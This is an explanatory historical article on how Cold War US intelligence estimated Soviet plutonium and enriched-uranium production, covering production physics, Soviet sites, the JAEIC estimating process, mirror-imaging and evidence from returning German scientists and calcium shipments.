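# Accuracy of Cold War intelligence estimates of Soviet fissile material production

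## Plutonium, enriched uranium and what an outsider has to estimate

From 1946 to 1991 US intelligence agencies tried to estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. Both are fissile materials, meaning they can sustain a nuclear explosion, and every nuclear weapon contains at least a few kilograms of one or the other. The Soviet government published no production figures, so the agencies inferred them from aerial and satellite photographs, electricity supply, radioactive gas in the air and the accounts of people who had worked in the programme.

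The results are hard to check. By 2010, only the United States and the United Kingdom had declared their military stocks of both plutonium and enriched uranium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, 2010). Russia had not, so outsiders have to reconstruct Soviet production from plant histories, technical articles and memoirs. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, used this method to estimate production of weapon-grade uranium at about 1,250 tonnes, plus or minus 120. Many US estimates from the later Cold War also remain classified. Independent analysts published their own figures in those years, but they had much less information. Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985) includes a rough estimate of the Soviet plutonium stock but reports no public clue to the stock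 of weapon-grade uranium. Outside analysts face a comparable task today in estimating China's output of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models.

Washington wanted an estimate of Soviet fissile material because the supply limits how many warheads can be built. The plants that make the material are very large, and so harder to hide than warheads. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* explains that the CIA could combine the Soviet inventories of both materials with data on warhead designs to estimate the size and make-up of the stockpile, and from that the Soviet capacity to strike. Washington also needed the estimate for arms control. Between 1956 and 1969 the United States repeatedly proposed that both sides stop producing fissile material for weapons, and such an agreement is only useful if each side can detect cheating. The Scientific American article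 considered it adequate to detect, within a few years, secret production that added more than 1 percent a year to a stockpile. It put this at about five tonnes of weapon-grade uranium or one tonne of plutonium a year, based on the US stockpile.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. When an atom of uranium-235 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases two or three neutrons. One of these splits another atom of uranium-235 and keeps the reaction going. Another may enter an atom of uranium-238, which turns into uranium-239, then neptunium-239 and finally plutonium-239. Operators later remove the fuel and reprocess it, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that US analysts learned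 to measure in the air.

Splitting atoms gives off heat, and this makes heat a measure of plutonium. A reactor makes about 0.9 kilogram of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 that it splits, by Scientific American's figures. Since a kilogram of split uranium-235 yields roughly 950 megawatt-days of heat, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts makes a little under one kilogram of plutonium a day, or some 350 kilograms in a year without stops. If it stands idle for half the year, it makes half as much. (These are megawatts of heat. A reactor that also generates electricity turns only a small part of the heat into power.)

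Burnup is the heat that each kilogram of fuel gives off during its time in the reactor. The longer fuel stays in, the higher its burnup and the more it accumulates heavier plutonium isotopes, which weapon designers prefer to avoid. US weapon-grade plutonium contains more than 93 percent plutonium-239. In typical spent fuel from power reactors, the share is 50 to 60 percent, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, though this plutonium would still work in a weapon. A country that wants weapon-grade plutonium therefore takes its fuel out early and needs a great deal of uranium.

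An outsider also needs to know the burnup to estimate plutonium output from uranium supply. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, his recollection of the CIA's work on a Siberian reactor, Lowenhaupt wrote that Soviet delegates at a 1958 conference in Geneva described the reactor as holding 200 tonnes of uranium. If the operators removed this fuel at a burnup of 0.5 megawatt-days per kilogram, one load would have produced 100,000 megawatt-days of heat and about 95 kilograms of plutonium. At twice the burnup, the same uranium would have produced nearly twice as much plutonium. An analyst who knows how much uranium went in but has to guess the burnup can be wrong about the plutonium by as large a factor as about the burnup.

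The same reactors can make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's yield. Operators put lithium-6 into the reactor, where it absorbs neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. An outsider cannot tell from the reactor's heat how the neutrons were divided, so US estimates counted both products in a combined unit called plutonium equivalent. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* summarizes a 1961 US estimate that counted 10 grams of tritium as one kilogram of plutonium for planning purposes. This rule is approximate. A neutron makes at most one atom of either material, and an atom of plutonium-239 weighs about 80 times as much as one of tritium, so 10 grams of tritium would correspond to about 800 grams of plutonium. More importantly, a figure in plutonium equivalent is an upper limit on the plutonium itself.

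### How a plant enriches uranium

The other route to a weapon is to raise the share of uranium-235. A practical weapon needs at least 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to exploit the small difference in their weight. In gaseous diffusion, compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of porous barriers in succession. Lighter molecules pass slightly more readily, so each barrier raises the share of uranium-235 by a tiny amount. The pumping takes enormous amounts of electricity. A gas centrifuge spins the gas instead, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall. US intelligence failed to detect the Soviet Union's switch from diffusion to centrifuges when it began. With the switch, electricity use fell by a factor of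 about ten while capacity doubled or tripled, according to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004).

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from three quantities: the uranium that goes in (feed, F), the enriched uranium that comes out (product, P) and the depleted uranium that the plant discards (tails, T), all in kilograms. With x as the share of uranium-235 in each, the separative work is

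SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

The operator chooses the tails assay, which is the share of uranium-235 left in the tails. World Nuclear University (2025) gives a usual range of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, compared with 0.711 percent in natural uranium, and says the choice depends on prices. When uranium is expensive, it pays to extract more uranium-235 from each kilogram, although this takes more separative work. It pays to discard richer tails when separative work is the scarcer input.

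The choice of tails assay affects how much a plant can produce. To make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium at a tails assay of 0.3 percent, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU. At 0.25 percent, it needs only 195 kilograms of natural uranium but 208 SWU. A plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year would therefore make about 5.2 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in the first case and 4.8 tonnes in the second, and its buildings and power lines would look the same in both. Two decades after the Cold War, Podvig still had to assume a value for the Soviet tails assay, and he estimated that this alone made the HEU total uncertain by about 5 percent either way.

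Outsiders also cannot tell from a plant's capacity in SWU what the plant is making, because the same equipment can produce fuel for power stations and submarines. In Podvig's reconstruction, about a third of all Soviet separative work through 1987 went to such uses.

### The Soviet production sites

The Soviet Union made its fissile material mostly in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and were known by the name of a nearby town plus a number. The CIA had its own names for them, usually taken from another place nearby, and Russia has since renamed them. The names and functions in the table come from Bukharin, and the reactor information comes from Podvig.

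| Soviet-era name | CIA name | Name today | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | Kyshtym | Ozersk | Plutonium (four reactors, built 1948–52) and tritium |
| Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | Seversk | Plutonium (five reactors, built 1955–65) and HEU |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | Zheleznogorsk | Plutonium (three underground reactors, built 1958–64) |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | Novouralsk | HEU |
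| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | Zelenogorsk | HEU |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | Lesnoy | HEU until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly |

One more large enrichment plant stood at Angarsk, near Lake Baikal. It made only low-enriched uranium, which the other plants presumably enriched further.

### From a site to a number of warheads

To estimate the number of warheads from this map, an outside analyst has to find the sites, estimate each site's capacity and how much of it is used, convert this into yearly output, add up the years and divide the stock by the amount of material in a warhead. Each step requires different evidence.

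Sites are the easiest part to estimate, because reactors need cooling water and diffusion plants need power lines, both of which are hard to conceal. The Soviet leadership knew this from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, urged Lavrenti Beria, who ran it, to move the first plutonium complex to a lake. Lake water would remove the need for cooling towers, which give off clouds of steam, especially in winter. Kurchatov dismissed the objection that a lake would help enemy pilots find their way, since that part of the Urals has many lakes of similar shape. Such concealment delayed identification of the sites. The 1961 estimate listed two plutonium sites and two diffusion plants as identified, with a probable third diffusion plant near Lake Baikal. By 1965, Bukharin finds, US intelligence had correctly identified every fissile material production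 centre.

Capacity is harder to estimate because it depends on the equipment indoors, while photographs show only the size of the buildings, and power lines and generating stations indicate only roughly how much electricity is available. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. One of these, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), put total Soviet reactor power at 900 to 1,200 megawatts from early 1952 to the end of 1953, which at steady running corresponds to roughly 300 to 400 kilograms of plutonium equivalent a year. The agencies had so little evidence about enrichment that they averaged several courses the Soviets might have followed. Eleven years later they had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity that went into the diffusion plants, but they were still very unsure how efficiently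 the plants used it.

The outsider must next estimate the reactor's operating rate. The best evidence is heat, either as vapour from cooling towers or as warm water in a river or lake, which infrared cameras can detect. Lowenhaupt gives the example of the Siberian reactor from the Geneva conference. The CIA concluded that it would run at 700 megawatts if its operators recirculated the cooling water, and at 1,700 megawatts if they let the hot water flow away. In both cases it would generate 100 megawatts of electricity and its cooling towers would give off 600 megawatts of heat. At the higher rate it would produce nearly two and a half times as much plutonium, but only the discharge channel would show the difference.

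An insider could in principle have supplied the yearly output, but the Soviet system made such a source very unlikely. Mikhail Gladyshev recalled that even when he was chief engineer of the plutonium plant at Ozersk, only the director of the complex knew the production plans, and that the staff prepared every document in a single copy. People who left the programme could describe buildings, equipment and colleagues, but hardly any of them could have known the total output.

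In the last two steps, the analyst converts yearly output into a stock and the stock into a number of weapons. To get the stock, the analyst adds up the output of all years and subtracts what the country used in reactors and tests or lost in processing. The number of weapons then depends on their design, which US scientists learned about mainly from the radioactive debris of Soviet atmospheric tests. The CIA showed in its 1954 estimate how much the number could vary with design. With the fissile material it estimated they had at the end of 1953, the Soviets could have built 180 weapons of 40 kilotons each, or 262 weapons of mixed sizes with more than twice the total yield.

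The effect of errors in yearly output on the estimated cumulative stock depends on the kind of error. If an analyst misjudges ten equal years by 10 percent each, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, most of the error cancels and the total is typically off by about 3 percent. A wrong assumption about plant efficiency or tails assay skews every year's estimate in the same direction, so the total is off by the full 10 percent. Missed growth is worse because the error increases each year. If a country's yearly output rises by one tonne every year while the analyst holds the estimate at the first year's level, by the tenth year the estimate is nine tonnes too low for yearly output and 45 tonnes too low for the stock.

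According to NonPro Archive, the 1961 estimate put cumulative Soviet production at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by the middle of that year and expected about 285 tonnes by mid-1966. Nearly three quarters of the later figure was uranium that had not yet been produced. When better evidence leads an analyst to correct the current year's output, the analyst also has to revise all the earlier years to correct the total. For the United States and Russia, the International Panel on Fissile Materials equates even a 1 percent uncertainty in the reconstructed stocks with hundreds of warheads.

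## The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee and the assumption that Soviet choices matched American ones

From late 1949 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) prepared the US government's estimates of the Soviet nuclear programme. Its members seldom had enough evidence to calculate Soviet output directly, so they filled many of the gaps with assumptions, and the programme they knew best was the American one. Critics have blamed some of the resulting errors on mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country will make the same choices as one's own.

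### The committee and its members

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) began on 21 November 1949, twelve weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, as a working group under a broader scientific committee. CIA records show that it became permanent in August 1952. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee had done the same work before it. *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), which that earlier committee produced, describes the project as of 1 July, and the Air Force attached it to its own estimate two weeks later. On 1 October, after the test became known, the earlier committee produced an extended estimate for Joint Chiefs of Staff planners.

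By December 1955 the CIA chaired JAEIC, and the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs and the FBI each had a member. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Agency took part on an ad hoc basis. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for the American reactors and enrichment plants, so the committee had direct access to people who knew how such plants operated in practice.

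The members disagreed about the committee's scope. When its terms of reference came up for approval in December 1955, the chairman, Herbert Scoville, warned the CIA's director that a military member might try to confine JAEIC to scientific and technical matters. Scoville thought the committee also had to consider military tactics and political implications to judge the Soviet programme as a whole. These wider questions also matter for production estimates, because a forecast of future output depends partly on how many weapons the Soviet leaders want.

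### How a draft became the agreed estimate

In its early years JAEIC reported about twice a year, and the process could be quick. It finished one estimate on 27 December 1950, and the next day the text went to the Intelligence Advisory Committee, on which the agencies' intelligence chiefs sat. The chiefs had a week to respond and would meet only if someone had major comments. On 12 January Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, sent out the CIA's *Semi-Annual Estimate of the Status of the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1951). President Truman had ordered strict limits on distribution, so each office received a single copy. The Research and Development Board and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, two defence bodies with obvious technical expertise, received none and had to consult another committee's copy.

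By February 1954 JAEIC's estimate was part of the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) series. Sherman Kent (1975), who directed the drafting of NIEs for many years, describes how they were made. Once an estimate had been scheduled and its terms of reference set, the agencies contributed material for a draft, which their representatives then negotiated. The intelligence chiefs gave final clearance, and an agency that still disagreed could enter a formal dissent. According to the CIA, JAEIC itself prepared and agreed on the text of the February 1954 estimate. The FBI abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction.

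When the evidence fitted several possibilities, the committee could settle on a middle figure, as it did for uranium-235 in 1954. An average gives military planners a single number, but it may not match what the Soviets were doing.

A group of expert consultants also worked with JAEIC on the 1954 estimate and concurred in its conclusions. Consultants could correct mistakes, as in 1948, when discussions with geologists helped persuade the CIA that it had put Soviet uranium reserves too low. But American experts could also bring American assumptions with them. Abbot Smith, who drafted estimates at the CIA, gives an example from missile intelligence in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. US agencies overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have around 1961, and Smith thought the main basis for the estimate was probably the opinion of the best US missile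 experts on how many could be manufactured in a given time.

### Recorded dissents

In January 1951, JAEIC's members and their superiors disagreed over a summary the committee had prepared of its latest estimate. The summary left out the most sensitive nuclear data so that more people could read it. The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs dissented over the wording and technical implications of one paragraph. According to CIA records, JAEIC's members met on 19 January and found that they agreed on the ideas, and the CIA circulated a revised text the next day.

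The July dispute was over the estimate itself. JAEIC's Air Force member had reservations, and its Navy member wrote a minority report. At a meeting on 19 July the CIA's director told the committee to reconsider. Four days later it had a revised version that all its members accepted. The covering memorandum mentions the director's instruction but no new evidence. The President and the congressional committee on atomic energy were on the distribution list, but they would probably not have learned from the agreed version that the Navy had disagreed.

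The CIA released the covering memoranda from both disputes without the disputed text. The memoranda name the services that objected, but not their reasons or any disputed figures. A later disagreement did concern production. NonPro Archive notes that the evidence behind the 1961 estimate led to differing figures for plutonium equivalent, but not which agency favoured which figure. One difficulty was that analysts suspected there were more plutonium sites but could not confirm them.

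An agency that disagreed with an NIE could state its view in a footnote, and Abbot Smith wrote that many NIEs carried one or more. But he also thought that senior readers paid little attention to qualifications. A planner who read only the main text would have thought its figure more certain than it was.

### What American industrialists told Groves

In May 1945 General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, began asking the companies that had built and run its plants how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar ones. He also attended a meeting on 1 June at which four industrialists gave their views to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, collects the answers from the archives.

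| Industrialist | Company | Type of plant | Time the Soviets would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| G. W. Read | DuPont | Plutonium, as at Hanford | Longer than they would live |
| Walter Carpenter | DuPont | Plutonium, as at Hanford | At least four or five years, given the basic plans |
| George Bucher | Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation of uranium, as at Oak Ridge | At least three years to full operation, with German help |
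| James Rafferty | Union Carbide | Gaseous diffusion, as at Oak Ridge | At least ten years without American knowledge |

A fourth speaker at the June meeting, James White of Tennessee Eastman, gave no figure but doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough. Read based his opinion on an ammonia plant that DuPont had built in Moscow. He said the workers there had let the machinery pound itself to pieces. Groves predicted 20 years. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945.

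The shorter answers were fairly accurate. The CIA later judged that the first Soviet reactor able to make plutonium in quantity had probably started in 1948, three years after Carpenter spoke, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. Rafferty was much less accurate. By his estimate, a Soviet diffusion plant could not have run before 1955, but the Soviets exploded a bomb containing uranium-235 in 1951.

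Houghton calls Groves's forecast a classic case of mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would do things exactly as the Americans had. This seems only partly right. The Soviets did build plutonium reactors and diffusion plants of the same general kinds as the Americans had, so it was broadly correct to expect them to copy the American approach. Groves and the industrialists went wrong mainly by assuming that Soviet workers and factories were much worse than their own, which is close to the opposite of mirror-imaging.

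The charge fits better for how the Soviets organised the work. Carpenter reasoned from the 10,000 to 15,000 other companies that DuPont had needed to finish Hanford on time. The Soviet state did not depend on a comparable market of suppliers and could force people to work on the project. Bukharin reports that more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the first plutonium complex in late 1947, and that the state security organisation had the power to build and run its own nuclear facilities. The industrialists had good reason to doubt that Soviet industry could match what DuPont had done, but the Soviets did not have to use DuPont's methods.

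### The forecast of the first Soviet bomb

The intelligence agencies made a more careful forecast than Groves but were still wrong. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their forecast changed. The first version, from October 1946, was one paragraph in a short paper on several Soviet weapons programmes. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which drafted it, warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork", but later versions sounded more precise.

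| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. Their earliest possible date was about ten months too late, and their most probable date was nearly four years too late. The test surprised the analysts. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that they had not thought one likely in the near term.

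In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Rear Admiral Hillenkoetter (1948) told President Truman that projections from the available information still had to rely on US, British and Canadian experience. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had concurred in the estimate's forecast.

The June 1947 forecast shows how this projection worked. The analysts believed that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for, at most, a very small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would then progress at the American pace. The United States had taken about 31 months to go from that reactor to its first nuclear test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower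 limit".

Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline, because it made no allowance for what the Soviets gained from espionage, published American reports, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The Soviets did have these advantages, but the dates suggest that the American timetable was a good guide to this part of the work. The first Soviet experimental reactor started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test came 32 months later. The analysts' lower limit was wrong because they did not know about that reactor. Their assumption that the Soviets would work at the American pace was almost exactly right, and with the reactor's start date the same calculation would have given them the summer of 1949.

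The choice of 1953 as the most probable date had more to do with uranium. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and believed that a shortage of high-grade ore would hold the Soviets back. In 1947, shipments of a chemical used to make uranium metal gave them evidence of a programme large enough for two plutonium reactors. They set this evidence aside because they thought Soviet ore reserves were too small to supply such a programme. British intelligence also based its forecast mainly on the limited supply of uranium and arrived at January 1951. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the failure on estimates of ore supply that rested "entirely on geologic reasoning".

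Missing data and mirror-imaging are harder to separate in this case. Western analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were mining in the Urals. But the United States controlled most of the world's richest ore, some of it at least half uranium, and this may have encouraged analysts to treat rich ore as a requirement. By 1954 the CIA believed that most of the uranium from Eastern Europe came from ores averaging between 0.03 and 0.3 percent uranium oxide, and that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output.

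The July 1948 correction was also incomplete. When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet reserves, it increased the number of bombs it expected by 1955, to a maximum of 20 if the first bomb came in 1953 or 50 if it came in 1950. But it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

### Heavy water and graphite

A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. Both very pure graphite and heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, work as moderators. The Soviets chose graphite for the reactor that supplied their first bomb, and Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that they had done so to save time.

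In 1951 the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence wrote a working paper on Soviet heavy water research between 1940 and 1948. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale but was unaware that they had decided to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor. The working paper was not an official CIA publication, and its subject alone does not prove that JAEIC based any plutonium figure on heavy water.

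Mirror-imaging cannot explain this mistake, because an analyst who assumed that Kurchatov would follow the American example would have been right. The Americans had also chosen graphite for the Hanford reactors, and in 1942 Glenn Seaborg, who helped discover plutonium, described heavy water as only the second line of defence.

A more likely cause is that the CIA's sources had seen more of the heavy water work. In 1946 a German physicist who had gone to the Soviet Union for a job interview reported that a colleague, Max Vollmer, was working on heavy water production there. In autumn 1949, returning prisoners told US interrogators about a rumoured nuclear energy plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent, behind an electrified fence 30 feet high. The plant actually made heavy water. The graphite reactor stood inside a closed city, where staff had little contact with outsiders. Bukharin found that the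 Soviets also disguised uranium in their paperwork with code names such as lead, tar and bismuth, which differed between sites and changed from time to time.

Heavy water production was still useful evidence when analysts knew which reactors needed it. In a 1958 study of Soviet nuclear power, the CIA estimated the combined output of the country's two heavy water plants at about 100 tonnes a year. A single power station using heavy water needed 100 to 250 tonnes, so the CIA concluded that the Soviets planned no large station of this type in the near future. The same reasoning would have given a false upper limit for Soviet plutonium output in the late 1940s.

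### Estimates that allowed for Soviet differences

US analysts sometimes expected the Soviets to make different choices from the Americans. The July 1949 estimate assumed that they would extract twice as much plutonium from their uranium as the United States had been. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that uranium was relatively scarce in the Soviet Union, so its engineers should be more willing to accept the risks of leaving fuel in the reactor for longer. If they chose not to, the estimate of the maximum Soviet stockpile should fall by as much as half.

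This is close to the opposite of mirror-imaging, since the analysts reasoned from Soviet circumstances. There was still some American influence, because the United States had just recalculated the risks and was moving to the higher rate itself.

By February 1954 JAEIC had evidence of Soviet differences, and it wrote that in a number of instances Soviet practice did not follow that of the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. According to the CIA, the committee also noted that the plutonium in a Soviet test of September 1953 had undergone unusually high irradiation, which points to fuel with a high burnup. One test could not establish how the Soviets ran all their reactors, but it gave the committee a measurement to compare with American practice. JAEIC also said that espionage, German help and published Western literature had contributed substantially to the Soviet programme. As late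 as July 1950 the CIA had believed that the Soviets gained nothing from their spies in the Manhattan Project.

The committee had much less evidence about enriched uranium. It believed that production of uranium-235 had lagged behind that of plutonium but did not know whether the Soviets had planned this or run into technical trouble. Analysts who lack evidence about a foreign plant have to start from one they know, which for enrichment meant a gaseous diffusion plant. The Soviets later abandoned gaseous diffusion for centrifuges.

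## Returning German scientists and records of uranium supply

To replace such assumptions with evidence, the committee needed people who had worked inside the Soviet programme. Germans and Austrians were the largest group it could hope to reach. Soviet officials recruited about 400 scientists and technicians for nuclear work in 1945 and 1946, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). Some volunteered, others were pressured, and the officials took more technicians from prisoner-of-war camps.

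| Site | Leading specialists | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Sinop, near Sukhumi on the Black Sea | Manfred von Ardenne, Peter Adolf Thiessen, Max Steenbeck | Electromagnetic separation, diffusion barriers, centrifuges |
| Agudzeri, near Sukhumi | Gustav Hertz | Diffusion barriers and calculations for diffusion plants |
| Elektrostal, east of Moscow | Nikolaus Riehl | Uranium metal |
| Obninsk, south-west of Moscow | Heinz Pose | Research and power reactors |
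| Sungul, near Kyshtym | Hans Born | Radiation biology, separation of fission products |
| Moscow | Max Vollmer | Heavy water |

The CIA thought that Riehl's group had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It doubted that any of the Germans had contributed directly to weapons or to the reactors that made plutonium. Pavel Oleynikov, a Russian nuclear researcher quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), likewise concluded that the Soviets did not need German help to build a bomb, but that the help sped up their work. As witnesses, the Germans would therefore know most about uranium metal and enrichment research, and least about plutonium.

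### Isolation before release

The Soviet authorities knew that most of these Germans would one day go home, where Western intelligence could reach them. According to Bukharin, the authorities concentrated them at a few sites run by the security police, kept them away from weapons work and required a two-year "cooling-off" period before release. Most of the scientists waited about two and a half years. In autumn 1952 the authorities gathered them at Sukhumi, took them off all classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group left for Germany in March 1955. Former prisoners of war, who had spent their waiting period in ordinary factories, began to return in mid-1954.

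The Germans had also known rather little while they were working. The CIA learned from them that the Soviets often set up two groups on the same problem, one mixed and one purely Soviet. The Germans handed over their results but seldom saw those of the other group. The CIA's 1957 supplement on Sinop describes a team working on electromagnetic separation that moved to a Leningrad factory where a larger magnet was available. The team sent its data to Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow and received nothing in return. It could not use the local technical library, so it repeated work others had already done.

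### Operation Dragon

American and British intelligence first tried to place agents in East German institutes, but Soviet security defeated most of these attempts. They had more success with the mail. The German specialists could write home, always from the same Moscow post box, and the US Army intercepted most of their letters and passed them to British analysts, who studied them in detail. Lowenhaupt explains in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the two countries used the letters to prepare for the scientists' return. In 1951 they extended the scheme to all German scientists in the Soviet Union as Operation Dragon. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, distinguishes this from Dragon Return, under which, once scientists had gone to East Germany, the two services secretly encouraged them to defect and give interviews.

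Even after censorship, the letters could reveal where they were written. Those from Born's group described the weather at length, and in 1951 British analysts compared the descriptions for about a dozen days with Soviet weather charts. Only one stretch of the Urals matched them all. One writer had also described his journey there, including a day in a city with an underground railway, which at that time could only be Moscow. The analysts used his travel times and railway timetables to place the group near Kyshtym, the site of the first Soviet plutonium complex.

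When the scientists came home in 1955, Hertz, von Ardenne and Vollmer did not respond to Western approaches, but many of their staff did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Thiessen was one of the few Germans who had been inside a working enrichment plant, having visited Verkh-Neivinsk to advise on its early production problems. The interviewers could not question him because he was still in the Soviet Union when the CIA wrote its report.

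### What the interviews yielded

Several reports that became public in 2018 show what the interviewers learned. The CIA's 1957 supplement on Sungul contains a floor-level account of the institute and a list of dozens of its Soviet staff. It also describes what the Germans called "pile soup", a highly radioactive liquid delivered from late 1950 in one-litre steel canisters, usually ten at a time. The liquid contained a great deal of sodium and acetate but very little uranium or plutonium, so it was evidently waste from a reprocessing plant. This gave the CIA evidence that such a plant was running and some idea of its chemistry. But the Germans had seen only samples, and a few litres of waste are not enough to work out how much fuel a plant reprocesses.

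The Obninsk specialists could likewise describe the early work on reactors cooled with liquid metal, but Burr notes that Soviet secrecy kept them from learning the results. Around 1951 many of them noticed nearby construction of what turned out to be the country's first nuclear power station.

The interviews' most direct evidence about production concerned the barriers used in gaseous diffusion. Thiessen's group had designed a barrier made of nickel powder on a backing of very fine nickel mesh, and it was in full production by the end of 1949. Separately, the CIA learned in 1952 and 1953 that a Soviet purchasing office in Berlin was buying several million square feet of such mesh a year. The returning Germans knew how workers cut the mesh and that they wasted almost half of it, so analysts could roughly estimate the area of finished barrier from the mesh purchases.

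Analysts could not use this information about the tubes to calculate how many kilograms of enriched uranium the Soviets produced. The Germans had seen the tubes packed but did not know where they went. Analysts would also have needed to know how many tubes were replacements, how much gas passed through them and at what pressure, and how much of the plant used other barriers. The first Soviet diffusion plant had started with a different, flat barrier of Soviet design. Lowenhaupt inferred from the barrier's technical details that the Soviet plant must have run under considerably different conditions from the American one, so American experience was a poor substitute for the missing facts.

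One German group did supply an output figure. The CIA reported that the Elektrostal plant was making one ton of pure uranium metal a month by mid-1946. This was reactor fuel, not fissile material, and the figure was about nine years old when the scientists went home. More such figures may exist, because the CIA's supplement on Elektrostal is public only with deletions. But the Soviets had deliberately kept the Germans ignorant of the main production plants, and even Soviet engineers at those plants rarely knew the totals.

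Witnesses who had been at a production site also could not provide the details needed to estimate output. One source described to the CIA the underground plutonium complex at Krasnoyarsk-26 as it was in mid-1957, shortly before production began. The source had counted eight watchtowers, felt "tremendous heat" rising from a lift shaft and seen sweating workers come up for milk. Some people there believed it was a nuclear plant, but the guards had orders not to speculate. An analyst could tell from this account that the site was important and underground, but not how many reactors it would have or how much plutonium they would make.

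### Calcium as a measure of uranium metal

Shipping records gave analysts quantities that the scientists could not. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that the Bitterfeld works in East Germany had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Calcium can strip the fluorine from uranium fluoride and leave uranium metal, which the Soviets needed for reactor fuel. The Soviets had ordered 30 tons a month, so pure that the works had to distil it. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that analysts first checked that nothing else could explain the order. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of much less pure calcium for radio tubes, and non-nuclear users in the United States needed only 3 to 5 tons a year.

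Producing each atom of uranium metal takes two atoms of calcium, which together weigh about a third as much, so a ton of calcium could in theory yield nearly three tons of uranium. Allowing for losses, the analysts assumed about two. Thirty tons of calcium a month could therefore produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, or 720 tons a year. Two reactors like those at Hanford would have needed about 200 tons for their first load and 500 tons a year after that.

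The evidence was unusually good. In July 1947 an American source with access to the firm's records documented three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal. A British agent at Bitterfeld later supplied monthly shipping lists that itemized each box. Lowenhaupt believed that by 1948 the British knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviets did.

In June 1947 analysts set the calcium evidence aside because it implied more uranium than their ore estimate allowed, which was 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. The figures still conflicted in mid-1949. The stock of distilled calcium had reached 680 tons, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and at most 1,320. Analysts expected each ton of fuel to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At the higher yield, the calcium would have been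 enough for 600 kilograms of plutonium and the probable ore supply for 340.

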